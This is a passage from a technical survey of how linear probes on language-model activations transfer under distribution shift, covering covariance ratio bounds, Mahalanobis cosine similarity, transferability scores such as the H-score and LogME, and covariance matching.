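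There is some evidence that cross-validation on the source regularises language-model probes too little. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, trained probes on one language model and rotated them into the activations of another, so the model changed and, in some cases, the data did too. Logistic probes with a cross-validated penalty reached an AUROC of 0.91 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, while the difference of class means reached 0.97. They also gradually increased regularisation by mixing the within-class covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. Over 12 pairs of models, transferred AUROC rose all the way to full mixing on all four tasks. On a test of truthfulness, the last step raised the AUROC of transferred probes from 0.81 to 0.82 but lowered it from 0.93 to 0.87 for probes used on their own model, so cross-validation on the source would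 not have selected that step.

### More features than training examples

With fewer labelled examples than features, many different weight vectors fit the training labels perfectly. Ridge regression can still work well if a few major directions carry most of the source variance and the rest is spread thinly over a great many minor ones. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, determine when this survives a covariate shift. Their limit on the error due to label noise is, up to a constant,

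σ² × [tr(A_major)/n + (n/R) × Σ s_j t_j / Σ s_j²].

Here A_major is the whitened matrix restricted to the major directions, and the sums run over the minor ones, with source variance s_j and target second moment t_j. R is the effective number of minor directions, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance and there is no penalty. The first term is the trace formula again. The second is small if R is much larger than n and the target's second moments in the minor directions are, taken together, not much larger than the source's variances.

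This condition is much weaker than a small ρ. Suppose there are 100 training examples and 10,000 minor directions with equal source variance, and the target's second moment is 100 times as large along one of them. Then ρ is 100, but the sum in the noise term grows by only 1% and the corresponding factor for the bias roughly doubles. The training examples span so little of the space that the probe has hardly any weight along any one minor direction.

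Ridge regression does badly when the target varies substantially in many minor directions. In one of Tang and colleagues' constructions, a few major directions have source variance 1 and about √n minor ones have variance about 1/√n. If the target varies only in the major directions, the excess is of order 1/n. If it has variance 1 in every direction, the excess is at least of order 1/√n, which is 100 times as large at 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. No choice of penalty avoids this, because a small penalty leaves too much noise in the minor weights and a large one also shrinks the useful weights.

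*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) derives a similar two-part formula for the shortest weight vector that fits all training labels exactly, assuming the two matrices share eigenvectors. They point out that a shift can also help if it reduces variance in directions where the weights are noisy. In their image experiments, blurring the test images lowered the error and adding noise raised it.

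Principal component regression, which fits the probe only on the leading source directions, gets back to order 1/n in Tang and colleagues' construction because it gives the minor directions no weight. But this works only if the best weights lie mainly in the leading directions. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that condition for one model, Gemma-2-2b-it, which has 2,304 features per layer. They trained small nonlinear probes on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, to detect whether the model's answer was correct, and tested them on PopQA, which asks about obscure entities. Keeping 256 directions barely reduced performance on either dataset. With 64, the probe kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA, and with 16 it was no longer significantly better than chance on PopQA. A developer who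 looked only at source data could easily have kept too few directions.

### Why an estimated ratio is too large

Computing ρ requires estimates of both matrices. If there are fewer source activation vectors than features, M̂_S has no inverse, because some direction is perpendicular to every source example. The estimated source second moment along that direction is zero, while almost any target example has some component along it, so the estimated ρ is infinite whether or not there is a shift. The statistical theory of such ratios therefore assumes that the matrix in the denominator is estimated from more examples than features, as in *CLT for large dimensional general Fisher matrices and its applications* (2014). Estimating M_S doesn't require labels, so a developer can often add unlabelled source activations.

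Having more examples than features makes the estimate finite but not accurate. The estimated ρ is a maximum over all directions, and among thousands of directions there will be some in which the source sample happens to vary too little and the target sample too much. Suppose there is no shift, and let y be the number of features divided by the number of source examples, and c the same for the target. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, give the upper edge of the estimated ratios in the limit of many features and examples:

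upper edge = [(1 + √(c + y − cy)) / (1 − y)]².

*Matrix Denoising with Partial Noise Statistics* (2022) cites a theorem that no eigenvalue lies outside the edges in this limit, so the largest eigenvalue, which is the estimated ρ, ends up at the upper edge. When each sample has twice as many examples as features, c and y are both ½ and the upper edge is (1.866/0.5)² ≈ 13.9, whereas the true ρ is 1.

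Wang and Yao also consider a target that differs from the source in a few directions. A true ratio above 1 raises the estimated ρ above its no-shift value only if that ratio exceeds the square root of the edge.

| Examples per feature, in each sample | Estimated ρ without any shift | Smallest true ratio that shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

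For 4,096 features, the last row requires about 410,000 examples from each distribution. Estimates of ratios above the threshold are also too large. A true ratio of 25 in one direction is estimated as about 53 with two examples per feature and about 28 with ten. The overestimate is conservative, but it can make the bound too loose to be useful.

The size of the source sample matters far more than that of the target sample, because the source covariance matrix is inverted. With two examples per feature in each sample, the edge is 13.9. Unlimited target data would lower it only to 11.7, while unlimited source data would lower it to 2.9.

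The formula assumes that examples are independent, but activations often are not. Bhandari and colleagues had about 643,000 training examples for Gemma, or 280 per feature, but these came from only 20,000 questions, or fewer than nine per feature. The true noise level lies between the values the formula gives for these two ratios.

The difference bound is easier to estimate because it doesn't require inverting a matrix. For features without heavy tails, the error in a second-moment matrix estimated from n examples is roughly √(r/n) times the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Here r is the effective rank, which is the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue and can be far below the number of features. With an effective rank of 100 and 10,000 examples, the error is about 10% of the largest eigenvalue.

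### The regularised ratio bound

Adding a constant λ > 0 to every eigenvalue of M_S makes it invertible. Let ρ_λ be the largest eigenvalue of

(M_S + λI)^(−1/2) M_T (M_S + λI)^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix. The argument for the ordinary ratio bound shows that uᵀM_T u is at most ρ_λ times uᵀ(M_S + λI)u. With u = w − w*, and a single best probe for both distributions, this becomes

target excess ≤ ρ_λ × (source excess + λ‖w − w*‖²).

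The λ in this bound can differ from the penalty used in training. When λ is small, ρ_λ is large and sensitive to sampling error in the flat directions. Increasing λ makes ρ_λ smaller and more stable, but the bound then relies on the unknown distance between w and w*. As λ goes to infinity, the bound approaches ‖M_T‖ ‖w − w*‖² and no longer uses the source data.

An intermediate λ can give a much tighter bound than either extreme. Suppose M_S = diag(100, 0.04), M_T = diag(100, 1) and the weight error is (0.01, 0.5). The source excess is 0.02 and the target excess is 0.26. With λ = 0 the bound is 25 × 0.02 = 0.5, and with a very large λ it is about 25. With λ = 0.96, ρ_λ is 1 and the bound is 0.02 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.26, almost exactly the target excess.

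The value 0.96 is the largest eigenvalue of M_T − M_S. When this eigenvalue is positive, setting λ equal to it makes ρ_λ at most 1, so the regularised bound is at least as tight as the difference bound. The regularised bound therefore includes the ratio bound at one value of λ and the difference bound at another. With exact matrices it holds for every λ, so anyone with a limit on ‖w − w*‖ can try many values and keep the smallest result.

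### Checking an estimate

Computing ρ between two halves of the source data shows how much of an estimated ρ is noise, since any value above 1 is due to sampling error. This baseline is comparable to the source–target estimate only if both use the same sample sizes, λ and treatment of the mean. If examples come in groups, such as several answers to one question, each group should stay in one half. Repeating the split shows how much the baseline varies. But a source–target estimate no higher than the baseline does not rule out a shift, because sampling error hides true ratios below the threshold in the table.

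The developer can also find the direction u with the highest estimated ratio in one part of the data, then measure the ratio of average squared scores along u in the held-out rest. Because u was chosen without the held-out data, this ratio will be close to 1 if there is no shift. For Gaussian scores and 4,096 held-out examples from each distribution, its standard error is about 3%. The result estimates a lower limit on ρ, because u may not be the true worst direction.

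Projecting activations onto the leading source components reduces the number of features, which reduces the inflation of ρ. Going from 4,096 features to 256 raises the number of examples per feature 16-fold. However, the ratio within those components does not account for the discarded ones, and the PopQA result shows that these can matter on the target even when they hardly matter on the source. It is worth measuring how much of the target's total second moment lies outside the projection. This requires no labels, but even a small share can carry information about the label.

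The third option is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, as Alpman and Altun did. Ledoit and Wolf's common version chooses the proportions from the data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares ways of inverting a covariance in a detector for adversarial prompts. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain inverse gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 61.3, against 86.3 with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. Adding a fixed constant to the diagonal gave 86.0, and ignoring all correlations between features gave 85.2, so nearly any regularisation gave most of the improvement. The paper recommends Ledoit–Wolf especially when data are scarce, but in its test with 100 examples the fixed constant scored higher, at 81.7 against 79.6. Bhandari and colleagues, with 280 to 600 training examples per feature, found that shrinkage made almost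 no difference to their linear probes.

Shrinkage lowers the estimated ρ, but the smaller value alone does not bound the target error. Mixing M_S with the identity is equivalent to adding λI to it and rescaling, so the bound must also include the term λ‖w − w*‖².

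## Predicting one probe's transfer with Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The ratio and difference bounds cover the worst mistake a probe could make, so they are often far too large for a particular probe. Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) instead evaluates one probe on one target by comparing it with a reference probe trained on that target. On language-model activations, MCS tracks the AUROC of transferred probes almost perfectly, but training the reference probe requires labelled target data.

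### A cosine weighted by the target covariance

The ordinary cosine between two weight vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. MCS puts the target covariance into each of these products:

MCS(u, v) = uᵀC_T v / √(uᵀC_T u · vᵀC_T v).

MCS is the correlation coefficient between the two probes' scores on target data, since its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. Like AUROC, it doesn't change when either probe's scores are shifted or multiplied by a positive constant. If both sets of scores are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, their average squared difference is 2(1 − MCS). The MCS between the best source probe and the best target probe is therefore a scale-free version of the gap between them.

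The name is a little misleading, because the Mahalanobis distance between two data points uses the inverse of the covariance, while MCS uses the covariance itself. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) explain in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that weights and data points transform in opposite ways. Multiplying a feature by 5 means its weight must be divided by 5 to give the same scores, and the similarity stays the same only if it uses the covariance itself. In the two-feature example, MCS is 0.995 on the source and 0.894 on the target, the same cosines that earlier gave the two probes' rates of disagreement. Using the inverse of the source covariance would give 0.37, because the inverse puts the most weight on the feature that hardly varies.

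The ordinary cosine has a milder form of the same problem, since it counts every direction equally. Suppose two probes both give weight 1 to a feature with variance 1. Each also has independent random weights of about 0.05 on 8,000 other features, each with variance 0.0001. The random weights add 20 to each probe's squared length, so the ordinary cosine is about 0.05 and the probes look unrelated. But those weights add only 0.002 to the variance of each probe's scores, so the MCS is about 0.998.

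### Results on language models

In February 2026, Ying and colleagues reported that MCS predicted how well truth probes transferred between datasets in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained a logistic probe on each dataset, tested it on the others, and plotted its AUROC against its MCS with the probe trained on the test dataset. A linear fit to MCS explained 98% of the variance in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Most ordinary cosines were near zero, including those for one pair of datasets with a transferred AUROC of 0.99 and another with 0.60. In simulations with five kinds of data, some with very heavy tails, R² was at least 0.957 for MCS and at most 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

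Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test in June 2026 to three models, four layers of the largest one, and 24 datasets. Ten datasets concern truthfulness, six concern the gender of a writer or of a person in the text, and eight are general language benchmarks on topics such as sentiment. They split each target dataset in half, using one half for the reference probe and the covariance and the other for the AUROC, so that no example was used for both.

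| Model and data | R², MCS | R², ordinary cosine | R², MCS with variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Same model and data, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.990, 0.963, 0.976 | roughly 0.42–0.63 | 0.620, 0.443, 0.422 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 | 0.675 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
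| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 | 0.438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness (7 datasets) | 0.994 | 0.656 | 0.717 |

The last column uses a version of MCS that keeps each feature's variance but sets all correlations between features to zero. Overall, it does no better than the ordinary cosine, so the correlations are essential. Shrinking the covariance with Ledoit and Wolf's method changed R² by at most 0.001. This is unsurprising because MCS never inverts the covariance, and the low-variance directions that make ρ hard to estimate contribute almost nothing to MCS.

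The two papers report different R² values for the ordinary cosine on the same model and layer, 0.56 and 0.441. The first used five-fold cross-validation, and the second trained on half of each dataset. Smaller training sets leave more noise in the weights along flat directions, which would lower R² for the ordinary cosine but barely affect it for MCS.

Even with an R² of 0.98, predictions for individual probes have some error. If the AUROCs in a collection have a standard deviation of 0.2, the line's predictions are typically off by about 0.03. At the lowest R² in the table, 0.935, they would typically be off by about 0.05.

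### AUROC for Gaussian scores

The theory starts from a target with equal numbers of positives and negatives. In this section, δ stands for the difference between the target's class means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, not for the shift between source and target. Let Σ be the average of the two covariances within the classes, also called the pooled covariance. The overall mean lies halfway between the class means, so each class mean is δ/2 away from it, and

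C_T = Σ + δδᵀ/4.

The signal-to-noise ratio of a probe w is the distance between its two mean scores, measured in standard deviations within a class:

s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

AUROC depends on the difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative, which has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, since the variances of the two classes add. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, the difference is too, and

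AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the earlier one-feature example, with class means of +1 and −1 and variance 1, s is 2 and AUROC is 0.92.

The formula requires the scores to be Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than requiring Gaussian activations, because a score sums thousands of activations and such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that 73% of their score distributions had skewness within ±0.5 and 79% had excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails, within ±1.

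### The closed form for MCS

The reference probe in the theory is the one with the highest possible s. To find it, put a = Σ^(1/2)w and b = Σ^(−1/2)δ, so that s = a·b/‖a‖. This is largest when a points in the same direction as b, which makes w proportional to Σ⁻¹δ. R. A. Fisher introduced this direction in 1936. Its signal-to-noise ratio is

Δ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

the Fisher distance between the classes. Up to its length, the Fisher direction is also the best least-squares probe on the target, w*_T, when the probe has an offset.

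Let r = Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying by the total covariance gives C_T r = (1 + Δ²/4)δ, a multiple of the difference between class means. The three products in the definition of MCS are then

wᵀC_T r = (1 + Δ²/4) w·δ

wᵀC_T w = (1 + s²/4) wᵀΣw

rᵀC_T r = (1 + Δ²/4) Δ².

Dividing the first by the square root of the product of the other two gives the theorem of Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, here slightly rearranged:

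MCS(w, r) = [s/√(4 + s²)] / [Δ/√(4 + Δ²)].

The numerator is the correlation between the probe's scores and the labels, coded +1 and −1, and the denominator is the same correlation for the reference probe. So MCS measures how well a probe's scores correlate with the target labels, relative to the best linear probe. When Δ is very large, the best probe's scores correlate almost perfectly with the labels, and MCS approaches s/√(4 + s²).

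| s | AUROC | MCS, Δ very large | 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS, Δ very large | MCS, Δ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.29 | −0.37 | 0.29 | −0.43 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The AUROC in the first row is close to the 0.28 that Ying and colleagues measured for a probe whose ranking reversed on a new dataset.

As functions of s, both AUROC and MCS are S-shaped, steep around zero and flat at the ends. Plotting one against the other nearly cancels the curvature. For very large Δ, the slope of AUROC against MCS is

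(1/√π) × e^(−s²/4) × (1 + s²/4)^(3/2).

The slope is 1/√π, or about 0.564, at s = 0. It rises to 0.629 at s = √2, returns to 0.564 near s = 2.1, and then falls towards zero. The curve is therefore nearly straight up to an MCS of about 0.73 and then flattens. It has to flatten because AUROC cannot exceed 1, and a constant slope of 0.564 would take it to 1.06 at an MCS of 1. The slopes fitted to the language-model data are close to 0.564, and most are slightly lower, as expected if some of the probes lie on the flatter part of the curve.

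For a single target, a smaller Δ only stretches the MCS axis. But the R² values in the first table pool many targets, and one line can fit them all only if their slopes are the same. The slope is proportional to Δ/√(4 + Δ²), which is within 0.5% of its limit once Δ exceeds 20.

### When the relationship fails

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte tested four departures from these conditions. In the first, they replaced the total covariance C_T with the pooled covariance Σ. MCS then equals s/Δ exactly, so it no longer flattens at the ends and the two curves do not cancel. It also varies with the target's Δ, so a probe with s = 2 has an MCS of 0.1 if Δ is 20 and 0.01 if Δ is 200, though its AUROC is 0.92 on both targets. On the truthfulness data, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83.

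The second was to use the difference of class means as the reference probe, which lowered R² to 0.79. The derivation requires C_T r to be a multiple of δ. With r = δ, the numerator gains an extra term, wᵀΣδ, which depends on how noise is correlated across features and does not measure how well w separates the classes. This requirement applies only to the reference. The theorem holds for every w, so the transferred probe can come from any training method. The main experiments used logistic regression as the reference, and replacing it with the estimated Fisher direction raised R² in six of the eight conditions, to 0.982 on the general benchmarks.

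A single line also fits poorly when the Fisher distance Δ is small, because the slope varies with Δ. The slope at the centre is about 0.25 when Δ is 1, 0.40 when Δ is 2 and 0.47 when Δ is 3. In simulated data with Δ between 0.1 and 2, the relationship was nearly linear for each target, but a single line fitted to all targets had an R² of only 0.666.

The fourth departure, class imbalance, is the most relevant to monitoring. If a share π of examples is positive, the ¼ in the formulas becomes π(1 − π), which is about 25 times smaller when 1% of examples are attacks. When Δ is very large, a probe with s = 2 then has an MCS of about 0.20 instead of 0.71, but its AUROC is still 0.92. Across simulated targets with between 50% and 0.4% positives, R² was 0.84. The reference probe requires labels anyway, so this is easy to fix by weighting the two classes equally when computing the covariance.

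Using the uncentred matrix M_T would also be a mistake. When the mean activation is large, the uncentred cosine mostly compares the two probes' average scores, which have no effect on AUROC. Suppose a probe's scores and the reference's scores on the target data are uncorrelated, and both have mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The MCS is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, but the uncentred cosine is 25/26, or 0.96. For a good probe with the same mean and standard deviation but an MCS of 0.9, it is 0.996. If the uncorrelated probe's mean score were −5 instead, its uncentred cosine would be −0.96.

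### What MCS guarantees without Gaussian scores or labels

The closed form for MCS is an exact identity. It requires balanced classes and the true Fisher direction but no assumption about the shape of the distributions. The step from s to AUROC does require Gaussian scores. Without them, Cantelli's inequality still gives a guarantee. The difference between a positive and a negative score has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw, so for any positive s,

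AUROC ≥ s²/(2 + s²).

This guarantees 0.84 for s = 3.3, compared with 0.99 for Gaussian scores. It guarantees 0.67 for s = 2 and only 0.33 for s = 1, which is worse than chance. The near-straight line is an empirical pattern with a good explanation, but a probe with unusual score distributions could fall far from it.

The larger limitation is the need for target labels, because the reference probe has to learn the target's labelling rule. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte list this requirement first among their limitations. Anyone with those labels can measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.9 measured on 100 positives and 100 negatives has a standard error of about 0.02, which is no worse than the typical error of the MCS line. Training a good reference probe in thousands of dimensions usually takes more labels than that. MCS is therefore more useful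 for explaining transfer than for predicting it. For example, it can show that two truth probes with nearly perpendicular weights still produce almost the same scores.

The same paper suggests replacing the reference with one from an unsupervised method such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. That would remove the need for labels, but the direction may be far from the Fisher direction, as the difference of means is. The method also does not determine which end of the direction corresponds to true statements, so it alone cannot distinguish an AUROC of 0.9 from one of 0.1.

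### Fisher distances that are too large

The claim that all targets share one slope rests on measured Fisher distances, which range from 22 to 2,725 across the datasets and models. These values are hard to believe as properties of the data. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the error rate of the Fisher direction for balanced Gaussian classes as Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the Fisher distance, so a distance of 22 would mean fewer than one error in 10²⁷ examples. But the better probes typically have a held-out AUROC of 0.99 on their own data, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.3. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to about 2.3.

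The likely cause is overfitting, although Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte do not discuss it. They computed the distances on the training halves, which have at most about 2,000 examples, while the activations have 8,192 features in the largest model and more than 3,500 in the other two. *Classification Using Global and Local Mahalanobis Distances* (2024) notes that one cannot compute such distances with fewer examples than features without modifying the covariance matrix. Ying and his co-authors added 10⁻⁶ to the diagonal when computing their Fisher directions. If they did the same for the distances, any part of the estimated δ that lies in a direction with no variation within the classes contributes its length divided by √10⁻⁶, or 1,000 times its length, so a part of length 0.02 is enough to produce a Fisher distance of 20.

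Even for Gaussian data with twice as many examples as features, a true distance of 3.3 would be estimated at about 5.1. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) cites a result by Bickel and Levina that Fisher's method classifies poorly in high dimensions because the estimated covariance is close to singular. The held-out figure of 3.3 may itself be too low, because it comes from a trained reference probe, and the exact Fisher direction would do at least as well. So the true distances are probably above 3.3, but the held-out results give no reason to think they are close to 22.

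The inflated distances may have helped the fit. If the reference probe separates its training half almost perfectly, with little spread inside each class, its scores there are nearly a copy of the labels. MCS on that half is then nearly the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. For a probe trained elsewhere, that correlation is easy to estimate from a few hundred examples, and it should predict AUROC on the other half of the same dataset very well. This would explain why the linear fit is so close even though a few hundred examples are too few to estimate the true Fisher direction. It would also make the result less surprising, because both axes would measure how well the same probe separates the same target classes.

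With exact matrices, the slopes would vary more between targets. The central slope would be about 0.43 for Δ = 2.3 and 0.48 for Δ = 3.3, compared with 0.564 in the limit. One could test this explanation by computing the covariance and the reference probe's signal-to-noise ratio on labelled examples that were not used to train the reference probe.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Related research does forecast accuracy without target labels, but it relies on a stronger assumption. When the accuracy of many neural networks on a shifted dataset is plotted against their accuracy on the original one, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when this happens, the rate at which two networks make the same predictions also follows a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement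 rates and use it to convert source accuracy into target accuracy. The plots usually use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹ of the rate. If the agreement line has slope 0.8 and intercept 0, a classifier with 97.7% source accuracy, which is 2 on the probit scale, should score 1.6 on the target, or 94.5%.

Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) show in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* that linear classifiers can behave in the same way. They consider two balanced Gaussian classes with opposite means, and classifiers with no offset. Accuracy is then Φ(s/2), where s is the same signal-to-noise ratio as above. A shift that only rescales the class means or the covariance multiplies every classifier's s by the same factor, so target accuracy lies exactly on a line.

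Agreement also depends on how similar the two classifiers are, as measured by a Mahalanobis cosine that uses the within-class covariance, not the total covariance. This similarity must not be too high, because nearly identical probes agree whether or not they are right. By the numerical approximation of Baek and colleagues, if a shift lowers s by 10%, two probes with 84% source accuracy stay close to the accuracy line when their similarity is between −0.23 and 0.68. If the shift lowers s by 60%, the similarity has to be between 0.06 and 0.20.

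Both requirements are hard to meet with language-model probes. Regularised logistic probes trained to convergence on the same data all end up with the same weights, so a developer would have to create variety some other way, such as by starting from random weights and stopping training early, as in the theory. And when a few directions carry most of the variance, the similarities between pairs of probes vary widely and many pairs fall outside the required range. Baek and colleagues saw signs of this with linear probes on CLIP, an image model, tested on 19 kinds of image corruption. Accuracy followed a line under most corruptions, but the agreement line was noticeably weaker under six. With Gaussian noise added to the images, R² was 0.93 for accuracy and 0.78 for agreement. The activations in these six cases had more of their variance in a few directions. The truthfulness data also have most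 of their variance in relatively few directions, so probes on language models may well have the same problem.

The paper also addresses the more dangerous failure, in which agreement follows a line but accuracy does not. It proves that if one classifier falls below the accuracy line, its shortfall carries over into the agreement of some pair of classifiers, almost in full when the shift is small and the best classifier is much more accurate than the one that fell. For example, if the shift lowers s by 20% and the two source accuracies are 97.7% and 69%, at least 88% of the shortfall carries over. However, the proof covers only one of the three terms that make up the departure from the agreement line, and the other two could offset it. The theory also assumes that the class means keep their general direction. If they swapped places, the features and agreement rates would stay the same, but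 every accuracy a would become 1 − a.

The method has less support for squared error. Baek and colleagues note that earlier theory for squared error found lines with equal slopes but different intercepts, so the agreement line would give a biased estimate.

### Cosines between class-mean differences

The ordinary cosine does have a place in the theory of transfer, but between class-mean differences and not between trained probes. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, consider a concept such as shape that appears in two contexts, red objects and blue objects. The probe is the difference between the mean activations of red squares and red circles, scaled to length 1, and its task is to classify the blue objects. Let α be the cosine between the red difference and the blue one, d the length of the blue difference, and σ the standard deviation of the probe's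 scores within a blue class. The probe separates the two blue means by dα, so its signal-to-noise ratio is dα/σ. If the scores are Gaussian and the threshold is halfway between the blue means, then

error rate = Φ(−dα/(2σ)).

With balanced classes, recentring on the unlabelled blue data sets the threshold correctly. If α is negative, the error rate is above one half.

The formula is compatible with the finding that the ordinary cosine between trained probes predicts transfer poorly. It holds d and σ fixed, but both vary across datasets, and σ also depends on the probe's direction. With d = 4 and α = 0.5, the error rate is 16% if σ is 1 and 31% if σ is 2, even though the cosine is the same. The probe's weights here are also a difference of means, so they lack the large random components that logistic regression or an inverted covariance can add along flat directions.

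Yang and colleagues also changed the cosine directly. They prove that in very wide two-layer networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity cannot increase α. So they removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the layer where the probe reads its activations. They tested this in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, on 18 concepts, each defined by 80 word pairs, such as an English word and its Spanish translation. The cosine rose for all 18 concepts, and probe accuracy on new contexts rose or stayed the same for 17, but the average accuracy gain was only about one percentage point.

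## Scores that compare whole datasets or representations

MCS compares two particular probes. Many other scores use no trained probe and compare whole datasets, or measure how useful a network's activations are for a new task. Researchers call what these scores measure "transferability", which can mean either how well a new probe trained on target labels would do on the target, or how well the existing probe would do there unchanged. A developer with a deployed monitor needs to know the second, but researchers designed most of the published scores to measure the first. In the earlier example of one feature with reversed labels, a new probe makes no errors on the target, while the old one is wrong every time.

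### The H-score

Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *Occam's model*, describe the usual setting. Someone has a collection of pre-trained models and a labelled target dataset, and wants to know which model would be most accurate after fine-tuning, without having to fine-tune them all. An early score for this purpose is the H-score, which dates from 2019. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Transferability in Task Transfer Learning*, define it as

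H = tr(C_T⁻¹B),

where C_T is the covariance of the target activations and B is the covariance that remains after replacing each activation vector with the mean of its class.

With two classes, H has a simple meaning for linear probes. Let a share π of the examples be positive and δ be the difference between the class means. Then B = π(1 − π)δδᵀ, and

H = π(1 − π) δᵀC_T⁻¹δ.

For two classes, the H-score is the share of the label variance that the best target probe with an offset explains. If the labels are 0 and 1, the covariance of the features with the label is π(1 − π)δ and the label variance is π(1 − π). Substituting these into the standard formula for R² gives the H-score. For balanced classes with Fisher distance Δ, it equals Δ²/(4 + Δ²), so the feature with class means of +1 and −1 and within-class variance 1 has an H-score of 0.5. With K classes, the maximum H-score is K − 1.

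Bao and colleagues derive the formula by approximating the lowest log-loss a classifier can achieve on the given features. The approximation assumes that the features and labels are only weakly dependent, and the interpretation is exact only if the retrained layers are linear. *PACTran* (2022) objects that the H-score is optimal for a least-squares objective, which people rarely use for classification, but this is an advantage when the probe is itself trained with least squares.

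Bao and colleagues and a later survey, *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (2025), also interpret a high H-score as a sign that the class means are far apart and that the total variance, their measure of redundancy, is small. This is slightly misleading, because H depends only on how far apart the class means are relative to the covariance. For example, multiplying all activations by 10 raises the total variance 100-fold but leaves H unchanged.

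Bao and colleagues computed the H-score of five layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, for a new task with 100 classes. The log-loss of the retrained classifier fell almost linearly as the score rose.

The formula doesn't include the old probe's weights. Swapping the two classes changes δ to −δ but leaves δδᵀ, and therefore H, unchanged. In the reversed-label example, H is 1, its maximum, even though the old probe fails. A low H-score is more informative about the old probe, because the squared correlation between any linear probe's scores and the target labels is at most H. The old probe's unsquared correlation is √H times its MCS with the best target probe.

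The H-score is hard to estimate in high dimension for the same reason ρ is, because both require inverting a covariance matrix. If there are no more examples than features, the usual substitute for the inverse, the pseudoinverse, gives an H-score of K − 1 for almost any labels, even random ones. With 4,096 features and 8,192 examples, random two-class labels still give an average score of about 0.5.

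Ibrahim, Ponomareva and Mazumder (2021), in *Newer is not always better*, found that the sample H-score was about 75 times too large in a synthetic test with 1,000 features and ten classes. Since the score cannot exceed 9 with ten classes, either the true value was below about 0.12 or rounding errors from inverting the covariance added to the error. When they applied Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the covariance, the correlation between the H-score and actual performance rose by as much as 80 percentage points in about 164,000 fine-tuning trials.

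### LogME, NCE and LEEP

*LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids overfitting in a different way. It puts a linear model on the target features, gives the weights a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and averages the probability of the observed labels over all possible weights instead of choosing one weight vector. The LogME score is the logarithm of this average, divided by the number of examples, with the prior variance and the noise variance chosen to maximise it. The method also works for regression.

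Under this prior, w and −w are equally likely, so swapping +1 and −1 labels leaves LogME unchanged. The score also has no absolute scale. *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2023) points out that one can tell whether a LogME of 1 indicates good or bad transfer only by comparing it with other models' scores on the same target.

Two other scores, negative conditional entropy (NCE) and LEEP, do use the old classifier's outputs. NCE measures how much uncertainty about the true target label remains once the old classifier's decision is known. LEEP is a version that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. Both are poorly suited to judging an existing probe because they allow for relabelling its outputs. A binary probe that is wrong on every example leaves no uncertainty about the label, so its NCE is 0, the best possible value.

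Ibrahim and colleagues also show that these scores depend on the number of classes and on class imbalance, which makes them unreliable for comparing targets. For example, a probe whose decisions are unrelated to the label has an NCE of −0.69 on balanced data but −0.06 when 1% of prompts are attacks, because the imbalanced labels are less uncertain even without the probe.

### Matching covariances

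Unlike the scores above, covariance matching needs no target labels. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016) introduced the best-known version, CORAL (correlation alignment), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*. After centring both datasets, it multiplies each source activation vector by

A = C_T^(1/2) C_S^(−1/2).

The second factor whitens the source, and the first gives it the target's covariance. One then trains a new probe on the transformed source activations with their original labels. In practice, CORAL adds the identity matrix to both covariances for stability, but the calculations here omit that step.

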